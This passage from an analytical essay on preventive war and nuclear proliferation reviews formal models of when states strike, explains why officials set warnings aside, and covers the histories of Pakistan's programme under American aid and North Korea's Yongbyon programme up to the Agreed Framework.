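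On this account, detection is very valuable as long as the builder believes the threat of war behind it. The same condition appears in the single-strike model, where *p* × *L* must exceed *C* when intention is certain. That condition can fail, even when rivals are watching closely, if the builder has a powerful ally or can retaliate heavily, as Pakistan and North Korea could in their different ways.

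In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a nuclear programme that takes time. One state invests in the bomb and progresses at unpredictable moments, while the other receives imperfect information about its efforts. In this version, the two cannot strike a deal because the builder could always resume work in secret. The other state can prevent the bomb by attacking, but it then suffers the losses of war.

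If the builder gets the bomb first, there is no war in the model. Bas and Coe prove in their appendix that the observer makes concessions to avoid war. It keeps a share of whatever the two states dispute, equal to its chance of winning a war against the nuclear-armed builder plus the harm that war would do to the builder. The bomb lowers the observer's chance of winning, so the loss *L* consists of extra concessions.

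Bas and Coe predict that the observer will tolerate the programme while it is far from finished and attack only when the bomb seems imminent, provided that it would lose less by war than by making concessions. Much of the outcome then depends on luck, because news of a breakthrough may arrive too late to prevent a surprise bomb, or a report may exaggerate the builder's progress and lead the observer into a war it did not need. According to the Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe tested the prediction on 219 cases and found peacetime attacks in about 6% of those where estimates put success less than four years away, against 1.9% of the rest. The difference fits their prediction, but observers held back in almost all cases, even when success seemed near.

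Waiting until the last moment makes sense only if a strike will still work then. In Bas and Coe's model, a strike always works. But if the builder is making its programme harder to destroy, as in the single-strike example, the observer may wait until a strike can no longer work.

In the model, better monitoring can also make the bomb more likely. An observer with good intelligence is more likely to catch a builder that is close to success, but it can also relax when it sees that a programme has made little progress, and that may give the builder the time it needs.

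A later article, *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (Bas and Coe 2018), models bargaining between the two states. A deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one, and it is most likely either early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal. A late deal has to be more generous, even though the threat behind it is immediate attack. In the years between, sanctions are presumably too weak a threat and an attack is not yet a believable one. A builder that expects a generous late offer will turn down the early one, so an observer that habitually bargains at the last minute gives builders a reason to keep going.

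These models mostly concern doubt about what the builder is doing, but governments can also be unsure how much the bomb would change the balance of power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how far power is about to shift. In its model, states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Preventive war remains possible, but models that ignore this uncertainty predict too much of it.

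### Warnings that officials set aside

The explanations above treat delay as a calculation, but Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, thinks that officials often did not want to hear good warnings. In the eight cases his project reconstructed, policymakers "deflected, ignored, or downplayed" timely and persuasive intelligence at least as often as not, because they considered other objectives more urgent.

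His clearest example is Israel. American agencies had considerable evidence that Israelis had stolen between 100 and 300 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a plant in Pennsylvania, and that Israel had repeatedly deceived American inspectors. Washington was still unwilling to act decisively. The agencies made inaction easier by rarely pressing officials to respond, because they wanted to protect their sources and stay out of policy.

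The United States acted sooner against South Korea in the 1970s. The State Department had denied that India used American heavy water to make its first bomb, but Congress found out that it had and passed a new law on nuclear exports in 1978. When signs of a South Korean weapons effort appeared, the White House almost immediately pressed Seoul to give it up. It moved just as early against Taiwan, and succeeded in both cases.

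In *The Wrong Culprit*, a Washington Examiner article written after the search for Iraq's supposed weapons found none, Sokolski distinguishes strategic warning from tactical intelligence. Strategic warning that a country is working towards a weapon tends to come years ahead and is generally sound. Tactical intelligence about exactly what the country has and where has rarely been good, and he does not expect it to improve much. By the time an agency could prove such details, he argues, the only options left would be "to bomb or bribe". Bas and Coe describe the same two options as late attacks and generous late deals.

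The same complaint has been made about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An essay in The Cipher Brief by a former Defense Intelligence Agency official describes a "Warning Paradox". American intelligence predicted the invasion correctly and in public, yet governments waited until it had begun to impose the most consequential sanctions and send much more weaponry. The essay attributes the delay partly to incentives. An official who acts on a false warning suffers visible, personal consequences, while many people share the blame for ignoring a true one. The essay also argues that decision-makers get little practice in turning a phrase like "high confidence" into a plan, and that no single office has the authority to turn a warning into action.

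The author's team at a large company made the same forecast, and the company moved its staff out of danger in time. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because relocating staff is a much smaller step than confronting Russia.

Governments also had an argument for waiting. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026) treats Ukraine as proof that exposing an opponent's plans is not enough to deter it, since Putin expected sanctions and invaded anyway. But it also reports that John Kirby, then the Pentagon's press secretary, argued that sanctions imposed in advance would not deter Russia, because it would have nothing more to lose by invading. Kirby may have been wrong, but officials had considered early sanctions and chosen to wait.

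### Telling calculation from neglect

The two explanations overlap, because a delay can be rational for an official but bad for the country. Suppose the official deciding on a strike counts all the harm it would cause but only half the loss from a rival's bomb, which may well arrive in a successor's term. In the earlier example, *L* then counts as 50. At *p* = 0.6, the official is indifferent between striking and waiting even when the builder's intention is certain. A year later, at *p* = 0.4, no evidence is strong enough to justify a strike to the official, who would appear to outsiders to be ignoring a warning.

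Historians need estimates that officials wrote down at the time to tell the explanations apart, since anyone can justify a delay afterwards by picking values of *L* and *C* that fit. If the papers show real doubt about the builder's intention and a realistic hope of learning more, that supports rational delay. If officials were already sure and still asked for more proof, the request was probably an excuse, either for neglect or for a judgement that the consequences of a strike would be too serious whatever the evidence showed. A government that was really waiting for information should also have ordered more of it and decided roughly what finding would make it act.

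A high *C* can explain why a government did not bomb a plant, but it is a poor explanation for not delaying an export licence, so small measures are a better test than air strikes. Sokolski's complaint is strongest here, because he wants officials to take "modest, early actions" before only drastic ones remain. Even so, a small measure can have a high *C* if it offends an ally whose help the government needs.

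If governments delay for rational reasons, they should act when the odds of success or the drawbacks of acting change, or when the bomb comes closer. Bas and Coe's figures support this. Sokolski traces the quick response to South Korea's programme to a scandal in Washington, which was unrelated to how close the country was to a bomb. But South Korea also depended on American protection, which made it easy to press, so either the scandal or this dependence could explain the early action.

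Any fair count of warnings has to include false alarms. The Cipher Brief's list of ignored warnings, which includes those of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, contains only warnings that came true. Officials who acted on every warning of similar strength would also have acted on false alarms, and the list doesn't show how many of those there were.

A government that stays silent in public may still have noticed a violation and cared about it. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model a state that can choose to obscure a violation it detects, an option they do not give to a neutral monitor such as the IAEA. A government that does not intend to respond has some reason to keep quiet, because making a public accusation and then doing nothing would show other builders that they had little to fear. Pakistan in the 1980s is a harder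 test of both explanations than South Korea, because it depended on American aid and continued its programme under close American observation.

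## Pakistan: a programme run by an ally the United States needed

In January 1972, a month after India defeated it in a war that turned East Pakistan into Bangladesh, Pakistan began the nuclear weapons programme that the United States would watch. President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered the country's nuclear scientists in Multan and reportedly asked them for a bomb within three years. *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them* (Perkovich, 2006) reports that Bhutto had told a British journalist in 1965 that if India got the bomb, Pakistanis would have to "eat grass" and get one of their own.

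### The wrong plant

Pakistan first tried the plutonium route, and negotiated with a French firm for a large reprocessing plant for which it had no believable economic use. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the Ford and Carter administrations pressed France to drop the contract. The pressure worked, and France dropped it in August 1978, but by then Pakistan was also building a different plant.

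A. Q. Khan was working for a Dutch engineering firm when he wrote to Bhutto in 1974, offering to help Pakistan enrich uranium. He met Bhutto that December and returned home in January 1976 to lead the work. He brought blueprints for a plant belonging to Urenco, the European enrichment company, and, by one Pakistani account, the parts of at least one centrifuge. He also knew which European businesses could supply the rest.

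*The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, suggests that the Dutch may have had the best chance to stop A. Q. Khan in 1975, when they suspected him of spying. American analysts were watching for plutonium. In 1974 they had judged it "highly unlikely" that anyone could run a secret centrifuge programme without the United States getting some sign of it, but they did not discuss whether the sign might come too late. When the CIA studied Pakistan's prospects in April 1978, it considered only reprocessing, the plutonium route, and concluded that even a very crude device was "probably many years away".

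Later that year British customs officers noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases. Khan's buyers were seeking inverters, which supply centrifuge motors with high-frequency current. Britain acted too late to keep the inverters from Pakistan, whose engineers soon learned to copy them. According to the historian William Burr, it is still unclear exactly when and how Washington learned of Khan's espionage (Burr 2019, in *Maintain Impediments*).

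Success in stopping the French reprocessing plant led the United States to offer Pakistan aid again at a bad time. It had quietly stopped development aid in September 1977 because of the contract for the plant. On 2 October 1978, after the contract had collapsed, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Pakistan that aid could resume. Four days later, the State Department's Joseph Nye told Senator John Glenn that there were "indications" of a Pakistani attempt to acquire centrifuges.

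### Kahuta and the cutoff of April 1979

By January 1979, American intelligence believed that Pakistan had probably obtained all the critical technology for a centrifuge plant. Analysts thought Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, though they considered 1984 more likely. On 24 January the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, apparently showed satellite photographs of the plant at Kahuta to General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977. Zia called the claim "absolutely ridiculous" and offered to let American experts visit any place they liked. When Hummel took up the offer, the Foreign Ministry refused, saying that India did not allow inspections either. In March Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher raised the matter in person. Hummel told British and French diplomats afterwards that neither Zia nor his foreign minister had denied trying to build the bomb, and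 that both had refused to stop.

American officials therefore knew about the plant and its purpose when they still thought Pakistan was three to five years from a weapon. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred economic and military aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without appropriate safeguards. In January 1979 a White House committee decided not to invoke it, citing Pakistan's "critical importance", and considered asking Congress to change it. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, officials agreed that ending aid would complicate the American position in the Persian Gulf and would not help to stop the programme. But the evidence soon became too strong for them to avoid applying the law, and the press was about to publish the story. The committee had resolved to do no more than the law required, and the United States announced the cutoff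 on 6 April 1979.

The cutoff was a weak penalty for a country whose leaders regarded the bomb as a matter of national survival. When Vance resumed aid, the agreements that were ready came to $37 million, with another $40 million in food aid and $40 million under consideration.

Officials considered stronger measures, but each met objections. Two assistant secretaries proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid, which a colleague called an "audacious buy-off". Others blocked it, partly because Congress would never pay a country so plainly building a bomb. Gerard Smith, Carter's special envoy on proliferation, wanted an open international campaign, but the committee preferred to keep a low profile. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, turned down a proposed agreement with Pakistan not to build nuclear weapons. Smith toured Western Europe in November and found "little enthusiasm"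 for putting pressure on Pakistan.

That summer Smith had assured Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, that there was still time. Eklund doubted it, because the more work the Pakistanis did, the harder they would be to stop. The administration was coming to the same view. A State Department cable of June 1979, published in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, described the administration's efforts as having "reached a dead end". The administration no longer thought it could reverse construction of the enrichment plant. By September officials were discussing the narrower aim of keeping Pakistan from testing a bomb or passing the technology on.

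The United States had begun to settle for less than a halt to Pakistan's nuclear programme before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The invasion, which is usually given as the reason the United States let the programme continue, removed most of the remaining pressure.

### After the Soviet invasion

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pakistan became the route through which the United States could supply the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue "aside for the time being". Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The CIA reported that by April officials in Islamabad believed Washington was "reconciled" to a Pakistani nuclear capability. Pakistan kept working at Kahuta and on the site's air defences.

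Carter had wanted Congress to waive the sanctions for as long as Pakistan did not test a bomb. Congress gave that concession to Ronald Reagan instead, waiving the Symington Amendment in 1981 for five years, on conditions that included an end to aid if Pakistan tested. A larger aid package followed, with F-16 fighter-bombers. The administration reasoned that Pakistan wanted the bomb because it felt insecure, and that a closer military relationship would reduce its need for one. But the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned in March 1981 that "Pakistan will not give up this program".

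Reagan's officials kept watching, and they confronted Zia repeatedly. General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, presented the evidence to him in 1982 and reported that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar I ...". The declassified record of the following years comes from Burr's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Wilson Center, 2015) and the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

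| Date | What American officials had learned | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring to October 1982 | Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres of the kind used in bombs | Sent Walters to Zia twice |
| December 1982 | Secretary of State George Shultz saw "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances | Continued aid |
| August to September 1984 | Enrichment would give Pakistan the means to stockpile weapons | Asked Zia to enrich no further than 5%, without an explicit threat |
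| November 1984 to March 1985 | Zia's written reply left out the 5% limit | Notified Congress of plans to supply 500 Sidewinder missiles |
| June to October 1986 | Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" about the limit | Certified that Pakistan had no bomb |
| August to December 1987 | Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90% | Certified it again |

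Reagan had told Zia which activities would endanger American aid: unsafeguarded reprocessing, assembling a device, testing one, transferring the technology and, from 1984, enriching above 5%. Pakistan did enrich above 5%, and aid continued. Doubt about Pakistan's intentions therefore cannot explain the delay in the later 1980s.

The wording of the 1984 warning had already shown how reluctant the administration was. Adelman wanted Reagan to threaten explicitly to cut off aid, because a vague letter might lead Zia to expect aid even while he stockpiled weapons. The Pentagon preferred the phrase "gravest impact". Reagan's letter said that enrichment above 5% would have the same implications for the relationship as the other forbidden steps, but did not say what those implications were.

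The argument for holding back was serious. In September 1985 the CIA predicted that if the United States ended aid over the bomb, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and intensify his nuclear work. A cutoff might even drive him from power. Pakistan depended on American aid, but the United States depended on Pakistan for its Afghan policy. Neither could threaten the other without risking its own interests, so Zia could risk defying an American threat to end aid.

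### The yearly certificate

In 1985 Senator Glenn and others in Congress tried to make further aid conditional on the president stating that Pakistan neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon. No president could honestly have signed that. The White House and its supporters secured a weaker condition, the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Perkovich describes the amendment as a way to deflect Congress from serious sanctions.

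On a narrow reading of the word "possess", Pakistan could enrich uranium to 90% and make every component, and the president could still sign as long as nobody put the parts together. Reagan signed in October 1986. About a week later, a newspaper report preserved in CIA files, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, described intelligence, considered reliable inside the administration, of "dramatic progress" towards a weapon.

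The law was meant to force the government to act on what it knew, but it also gave officials a strong reason not to know. If the president could not certify, aid stopped, and with it much of the American effort in Afghanistan. The law set no smaller penalty for a smaller finding, so anyone who wanted aid to continue had to prevent the finding altogether. According to the Wilson Center, administration officials feared that certification would become impossible if the Pakistanis told them the truth about the programme. Zia seems to have understood this well. In 1984 he promised to do nothing to "embarrass" Reagan's administration, which he could do by avoiding publicity while the centrifuges kept running.

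A second law, the Solarz Amendment, also of 1985, had a similar outcome. It required an end to aid if a recipient government or its agents illegally tried to obtain American goods for a bomb. In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, who was trying to buy beryllium and a special high-strength steel used in centrifuges. His associate Inam ul-Haq fled the country at the last minute. Journalists have alleged that State Department officials warned Pakistan of the coming arrests. According to the declassified record of a meeting with Zia, Under Secretary Michael Armacost said that the department "did alert" Zia's government to an issue that needed urgent attention, but what the alerts contained is unknown.

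A jury convicted Pervez on 17 December 1987, the same day Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Twelve days later the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the purchasing network could not exist without government "approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz Amendment and immediately waived it on security grounds. Congressman James Leach had warned that the law put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was "virtually inevitable".

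Automatic penalties can force a reluctant administration to act, as the Symington Amendment did in 1979. But that law was triggered by the import of equipment, which government lawyers could establish from the evidence, whereas the Pressler Amendment relied on the president's own judgement about whether a bomb existed. The United States also had much less to lose in April 1979, before it was supplying a war through Pakistan.

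In 1990, after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush said that he could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Aid stopped, and the Congressional Record (1995) still listed 28 F-16s held up by the amendment. Perkovich dates Pakistan's basic weapons capability to 1987, so the penalty came about three years after the capability it was supposed to prevent. Many Pakistanis took it as proof that the United States cared about the rules only when it no longer needed Pakistan.

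### Richard Barlow

Richard Barlow analysed intelligence on Pakistan's programme at the CIA and moved to the Pentagon's non-proliferation office in early 1989, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Mother Jones' *Political Intelligence* relies largely on Barlow's recollection for what happened next. In 1989 he reported that Pakistan had built a nuclear bomb, a finding that would have ended American aid and a $1.4 billion sale of F-16s. His superiors dismissed the report as alarmist. A few months later, Barlow protested after a Pentagon official played down Pakistan's nuclear capabilities in testimony to Congress, and the Pentagon fired him.

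Other evidence supports the background to this account. The declassified papers confirm the enrichment above 90%, Pervez's conviction and officials' fear of an inconvenient finding. In 1992 a senior Pakistani official said his country had been able to assemble a weapon by 1987. But the papers don't show why Barlow lost his job. Only his own account links his dismissal to his protest, and Mother Jones includes no reply from the Pentagon.

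The finding that Pakistan could assemble a bomb by 1987 does not quite confirm Barlow's report that it had built one. His superiors could have accepted nearly all his evidence and still denied that Pakistan "possessed" a device. If Barlow is right that many colleagues shared his conclusion, the disagreement was mainly about whether to tell Congress.

### The raids India considered

India had more to fear from a Pakistani bomb than the United States did. In June 1979 Prime Minister Desai told the American ambassador that if he discovered Pakistan was ready to test a bomb, he would act at once "to smash it". CIA analysts thought India would not seriously consider air strikes until a bomb was imminent or Pakistan could stockpile the material for one out of reach, which would take at least two years.

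Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that India came close to attacking Kahuta several times. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to destroy it in 1982 and 1984, as did her son Rajiv Gandhi in 1986–87, each time in a joint operation with Israel. Indira Gandhi approved a raid, but it was called off at the "last minute". In a September 1981 estimate, American intelligence analysts had expected her to wait and see.

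Kahuta was a promising target in theory. Fuhrmann argues that bombing is more likely to delay a programme that depends on one main plant, as Iraq's did when Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor in 1981. The likely consequences were the greater obstacle to an Indian strike. Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". They also had reason to expect retaliation, since Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear plants in 1984. That summer, the CIA warned that an Indian strike was a "near-term possibility", that Pakistan would hit back at India's nuclear facilities, and that full-scale war would probably follow. State Department analysts had earlier pointed to Kahuta's strong defences and the risk of antagonising China.

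The United States wanted the programme stopped, but its policy probably also made an Indian raid less attractive. The F-16s and Sidewinder missiles it supplied strengthened the Pakistani air force that would have met the attackers. In September 1984 US officials drafted talking points for the ambassador in Islamabad that described an Indian attack as "likely" at some point and included an offer to help deter one as Pakistan moved towards safeguards. It is not known whether he made the offer.

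### What American pressure achieved

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, use declassified documents and interviews to compare Pakistan with Israel and South Africa. They argue that in each case the United States tried to prevent the bomb despite its other interests, rather than simply ignoring the programme. When that failed, they argue, it made deals to prevent tests, public declarations, the building of usable weapons, and transfers to other states. Bell et al. (2023) likewise count the deal to keep Pakistan's arsenal hidden among the successes of American policy.

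This argument has some force. A tested and openly deployed Pakistani bomb in the mid-1980s could well have pushed India to test again and build weapons faster, as American officials expected. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, eleven years after Perkovich thinks it could have. Most of the American effort described above was also real. Diplomats pursued exports across Europe, and customs agents made arrests.

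Reviewers have accepted the new evidence more readily than the conclusion drawn from it. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Hal Brands wonders whether Rabinowitz and Miller overstate their case on Pakistan, and cites Harold Brown's decision to set the issue aside. Julia Macdonald thinks they show that the United States did more than people assume, but do not overturn the view that Washington went easier on valuable allies.

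Despite the claims made for it, the policy failed to stop transfers of the technology, which Khan's network sold to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan also broke the enrichment limit and acquired the ability to assemble a weapon.

The absence of Pakistani tests before 1998 is the best evidence for Rabinowitz and Miller's view that American pressure restrained Pakistan, but that pressure is only one possible cause. Pakistan may not have needed a test. By 1985 Energy Department experts believed that it could have high confidence in its design without one, and its foreign minister had told Vance and Smith in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay in "its possession, not in its use". American pressure may have helped to hold Pakistan back in the 1980s, but India's own restraint from testing fits the whole period better. Pakistan lost the main reward for restraint when American aid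 ended in 1990, yet it waited another eight years. After India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, Pakistan announced six tests on 28 and 30 May, despite American attempts to talk it out of them.

Export controls may have slowed the programme. Britain and the United States ran a secret campaign from 1978 to 1981 to block sales of dual-use equipment, and officials believed they could delay the programme. Accounts differ on how long the delay was. In January 1979 American analysts expected Pakistan to have enough enriched uranium for a test by 1983 or 1984. The National Security Archive cites a later account that Pakistan had enough for a weapon by 1983, which would mean almost no delay. But in August 1984 the CIA still thought significant quantities were at least two years away, which would put Pakistan two or three years behind the forecast.

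Perkovich doubts that harder pressure would have stopped the programme. He thinks Pakistan's leaders were so determined to match India that no security guarantee would have satisfied them, and China was supplying a weapon design and other help while the United States tried to block imports. He may be right, but the United States never properly tested this. It cut off aid in 1979, when there was little to lose, and in 1990, when Pakistan could already build a bomb. It kept providing aid between 1981 and 1987, when the aid was large and the bomb was unfinished.

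## North Korea: a programme protected by the cost of war

North Korea was an enemy of the United States and had artillery in range of Seoul. The United States gave it no aid that could be cut off, and did not need its help in any war. American satellites had been photographing the area around Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, since the 1960s, and in 1980 one recorded the foundations of a new reactor.

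### A reactor with two possible uses

The reactor suited a country that had to work alone. It ran on natural uranium and followed declassified British blueprints, according to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), the opening chapter of a history by three former American officials. It was only 5 megawatts, but each full load of fuel would yield about 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five bombs.

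Analysts took several years to work out what North Korea's reactor could produce. In May 1983 the CIA still saw "no basis for believing" that the country had the facilities or materials for nuclear weapons. In April 1984 it told policymakers that the reactor, once finished, could make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium.

*North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), an article in the CIA's journal, traces what the agency wrote over the following years. Froscher led the agency's analysis of weapons proliferation, so he is partly judging his own office, and he relies on declassified papers that may leave out important evidence. The papers show that analysts knew what the reactor could produce but would not say what it was for. In 1985 they had no evidence of a reprocessing plant, and they thought a North Korean bomb might provoke South Korea into building its own. In 1986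 they considered it unlikely that North Korea would put a mainly military reactor at a known research centre, or agree to open it to inspectors. As late as March 1989 they wrote that the reactor "may be part of a civilian power generation program".

Much of this was reasonable, because Britain's Calder Hall reactor, which the North Korean one closely resembled, had made both plutonium for weapons and electricity for homes. Even a reprocessing plant would not have proved that the reactor was for weapons. The metal casing of this type of fuel corrodes in ordinary storage ponds, so the operator has to reprocess it sooner or later.

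Some of the innocent explanations were much weaker. By 1989 American officials knew of a building near the reactor that was six storeys high and about as long as two football fields. It was the reprocessing plant, but some analysts suggested that it was a factory for vinalon, a synthetic fibre. Nobody adequately explained why a textile plant would stand next to heavily guarded reactors.

Better evidence of North Korea's intention existed, but much of it was in foreign archives. In 1964, North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had asked China to share its atomic secrets, and China had refused. Froscher now thinks the even-handed assessments of the 1980s were too cautious. As long as the CIA allowed for a peaceful purpose, policymakers could put off dealing with the reactor.

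### A signature and the wrong form

In response to the 1984 warning, the United States pressed the Soviet Union to make NPT membership a condition of the power reactor sale it was negotiating with North Korea. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985. An American diplomat then serving in Seoul recalled hoping that this would "lay to rest any concern" about a North Korean bomb. The CIA took North Korea's joining as a sign of peaceful intent, but noted that inspections could not stop a government determined to build weapons.

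A new member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement. The IAEA sent North Korea the wrong form, and nobody in Vienna, Washington or Pyongyang noticed until the time was nearly up. The agency allowed another 18 months, which ran out in December 1988 with no agreement. North Korea signed in January 1992, and the IAEA first visited Yongbyon under the agreement that May. The reactor there had been running since the mid-1980s, and North Korea had already started work on a second one ten times as powerful.

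In 1986 the CIA treated North Korea's willingness to accept inspection as evidence of a peaceful purpose, although North Korea had only promised inspections and had not yet allowed any. By 1988 the agency had noticed the delay and wrote that the programme deserved "close scrutiny", but it still found no evidence of a weapons effort.

President George H. W. Bush's administration took North Korea's nuclear programme more seriously from 1989, partly because tests of powerful conventional explosives at Yongbyon suggested work on a bomb design. But officials disagreed about what to demand. One group, led by the State Department's Richard Kennedy, wanted North Korea to comply with the NPT and accept inspection. It opposed asking for more because the treaty permits reprocessing and Japan relied on that permission. Pentagon officials doubted that inspections would be enough and wanted no reprocessing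 anywhere in Korea. The Pentagon's view prevailed after Japan unexpectedly supported it, and in December 1991 the two Koreas promised not to have reprocessing or enrichment plants.

North Korea ended its long delay over inspections soon after the United States offered it things it wanted. Bush withdrew American nuclear weapons from South Korea in late 1991. South Korea cancelled the following year's Team Spirit, a huge annual exercise with American forces that the North regarded as a rehearsal for invasion. The United States also promised a meeting with a senior diplomat, which North Korea had sought for years.

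American officials did not expect these offers to be enough. Declassified papers in *Engaging North Korea* (Wampler, 2017) show them preparing for North Korea to act in bad faith and discussing in February 1992 which "nooses" they could tighten if it stalled. They had few ways to apply pressure themselves, and they thought China, the obvious source of pressure, was unlikely to do anything that might endanger the North Korean government.

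By then the intelligence agencies had changed their minds. In a December 1991 memorandum, analysts judged that sanctions "would not cause North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons program", and took for granted that it had one. Froscher found nothing in the declassified papers to explain the change. He suspects that the analysts, having just learned how badly they had underestimated Iraq, did not want to repeat the mistake.

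### The disputed plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel, as an experiment. A bomb needs roughly a hundred times as much. Inspectors collected samples that summer and autumn, and the analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium in more batches, and over a much longer period, than it had admitted. Nobody could tell from the samples whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

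The waste from reprocessing might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American intelligence gave the IAEA satellite pictures of what looked like camouflaged waste sites near the plant. When North Korea refused to let inspectors in, the agency demanded a "special inspection", which it had long had the right to do but had never done.

Relations were getting worse for other reasons. Washington turned down North Korean requests for further high-level talks in September and November 1992, insisting on progress with inspections first. In October the United States and South Korea announced that they were preparing to resume Team Spirit the next year. The American ambassador in Seoul, Donald Gregg, called this "one of the biggest mistakes" of American policy towards Korea. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The United States persuaded it to suspend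 the withdrawal in June, but North Korea still claimed a "special status" under the treaty and argued with inspectors about what they could see.

That November, American intelligence agencies reportedly estimated a "better than even" chance that North Korea had already made one or two bombs, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Three officials who worked on the crisis later complained that nobody could have known, and that the estimate had only helped the administration's critics. Gregg's successors in Seoul and their colleagues in Washington were still trying to prevent North Korea from getting the bomb while arguing over whether it already had one.

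In the spring of 1994 North Korea began to unload the reactor. The used fuel contained enough plutonium for four to six more bombs, depending on the estimate. It was also the best remaining evidence of the reactor's past operation, and North Korea removed the rods in a way that made this evidence very hard for inspectors to interpret. A State Department brief of 19 May, in files released by the US Department of Defense, notes press reports that the IAEA had verified the unloading and that Defense Secretary William Perry saw a near-term crisis.

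### The strike plan and the war behind it

Perry and Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defence, drew up a detailed plan to destroy the reactor with precision-guided bombs. They were "highly confident" that this would not release radioactivity into the air, according to their account, reported in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002). The plan also covered the hundreds of thousands of American troops needed for the war that "probably would have followed". Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025) describes a version that used stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. The buildings at Yongbyon stood above ground, so hitting them would have been easier than fighting the war that was likely to follow.

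The Pentagon estimated that the first three months of a war would leave 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops killed or wounded, according to an Associated Press story published by iNFOnews. This excluded civilians and North Koreans. Planners also produced a wider estimate, reported by the Washington Examiner, of up to a million military and civilian casualties on both sides. American commanders were sure they would win, but South Korea would be the battlefield. In April its defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, had told Perry that another war would see his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable published by the National Security Archive.

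The benefit of a strike was much smaller. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said later that nobody expected it to end the weapons programme. The aim was to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to negotiations. Any plutonium it had already separated could have been stored elsewhere. In the earlier model of a single strike, *p* was close to zero and *C* included a probable war, so even certainty about North Korea's intention would not have justified an attack.

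It is hard to say how close President Bill Clinton came to ordering a strike. He wrote in his memoirs, which Carpenter quotes, that he was determined to prevent a North Korean arsenal "even at the risk of war". But in April Perry had assured Rhee that the United States would not start a war. In June the administration's immediate plan was to seek UN sanctions and reinforce its troops in South Korea. This was dangerous too, and Perry thought the allies had to be ready for war before they imposed sanctions.

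On 16 June Perry was briefing Clinton and his advisers on the war plan when Gallucci left the room to take a call from Jimmy Carter, the former president, who was in Pyongyang on an unofficial visit. Kim Il Sung had told Carter that North Korea would freeze its programme in return for high-level talks, and Carter was about to announce this on CNN. The administration was furious at being bypassed but accepted the offer.

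### What the Agreed Framework stopped

Kim died that July, and the talks continued under his son, Kim Jong Il. On 21 October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its graphite reactors and reprocessing plant within a month and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In exchange, an American-led consortium would supply two light-water power reactors, with a target date of 2003. The negotiators considered this type of reactor harder to use for weapons. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. It would dismantle the old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

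The agreement also postponed the dispute over past plutonium. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its earlier reprocessing until a significant part of the reactor project was finished. The fuel unloaded in 1994 stayed at Yongbyon, although Gallucci had pressed to get it out of the country as soon as possible.

The freeze on the plutonium plant held for about eight years. In that time the small reactor could have made roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, but the two unfinished reactors could have made far more. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve*, published during the crisis, puts the output of the 50-megawatt reactor at about six bombs' worth a year, with full operation possible as early as 1995. Had it run from 1996 to 2002, it would have made enough plutonium for about 40 bombs. The other reactor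 was planned at 200 megawatts, which at the same rate per megawatt would have added another two dozen bombs' worth a year.

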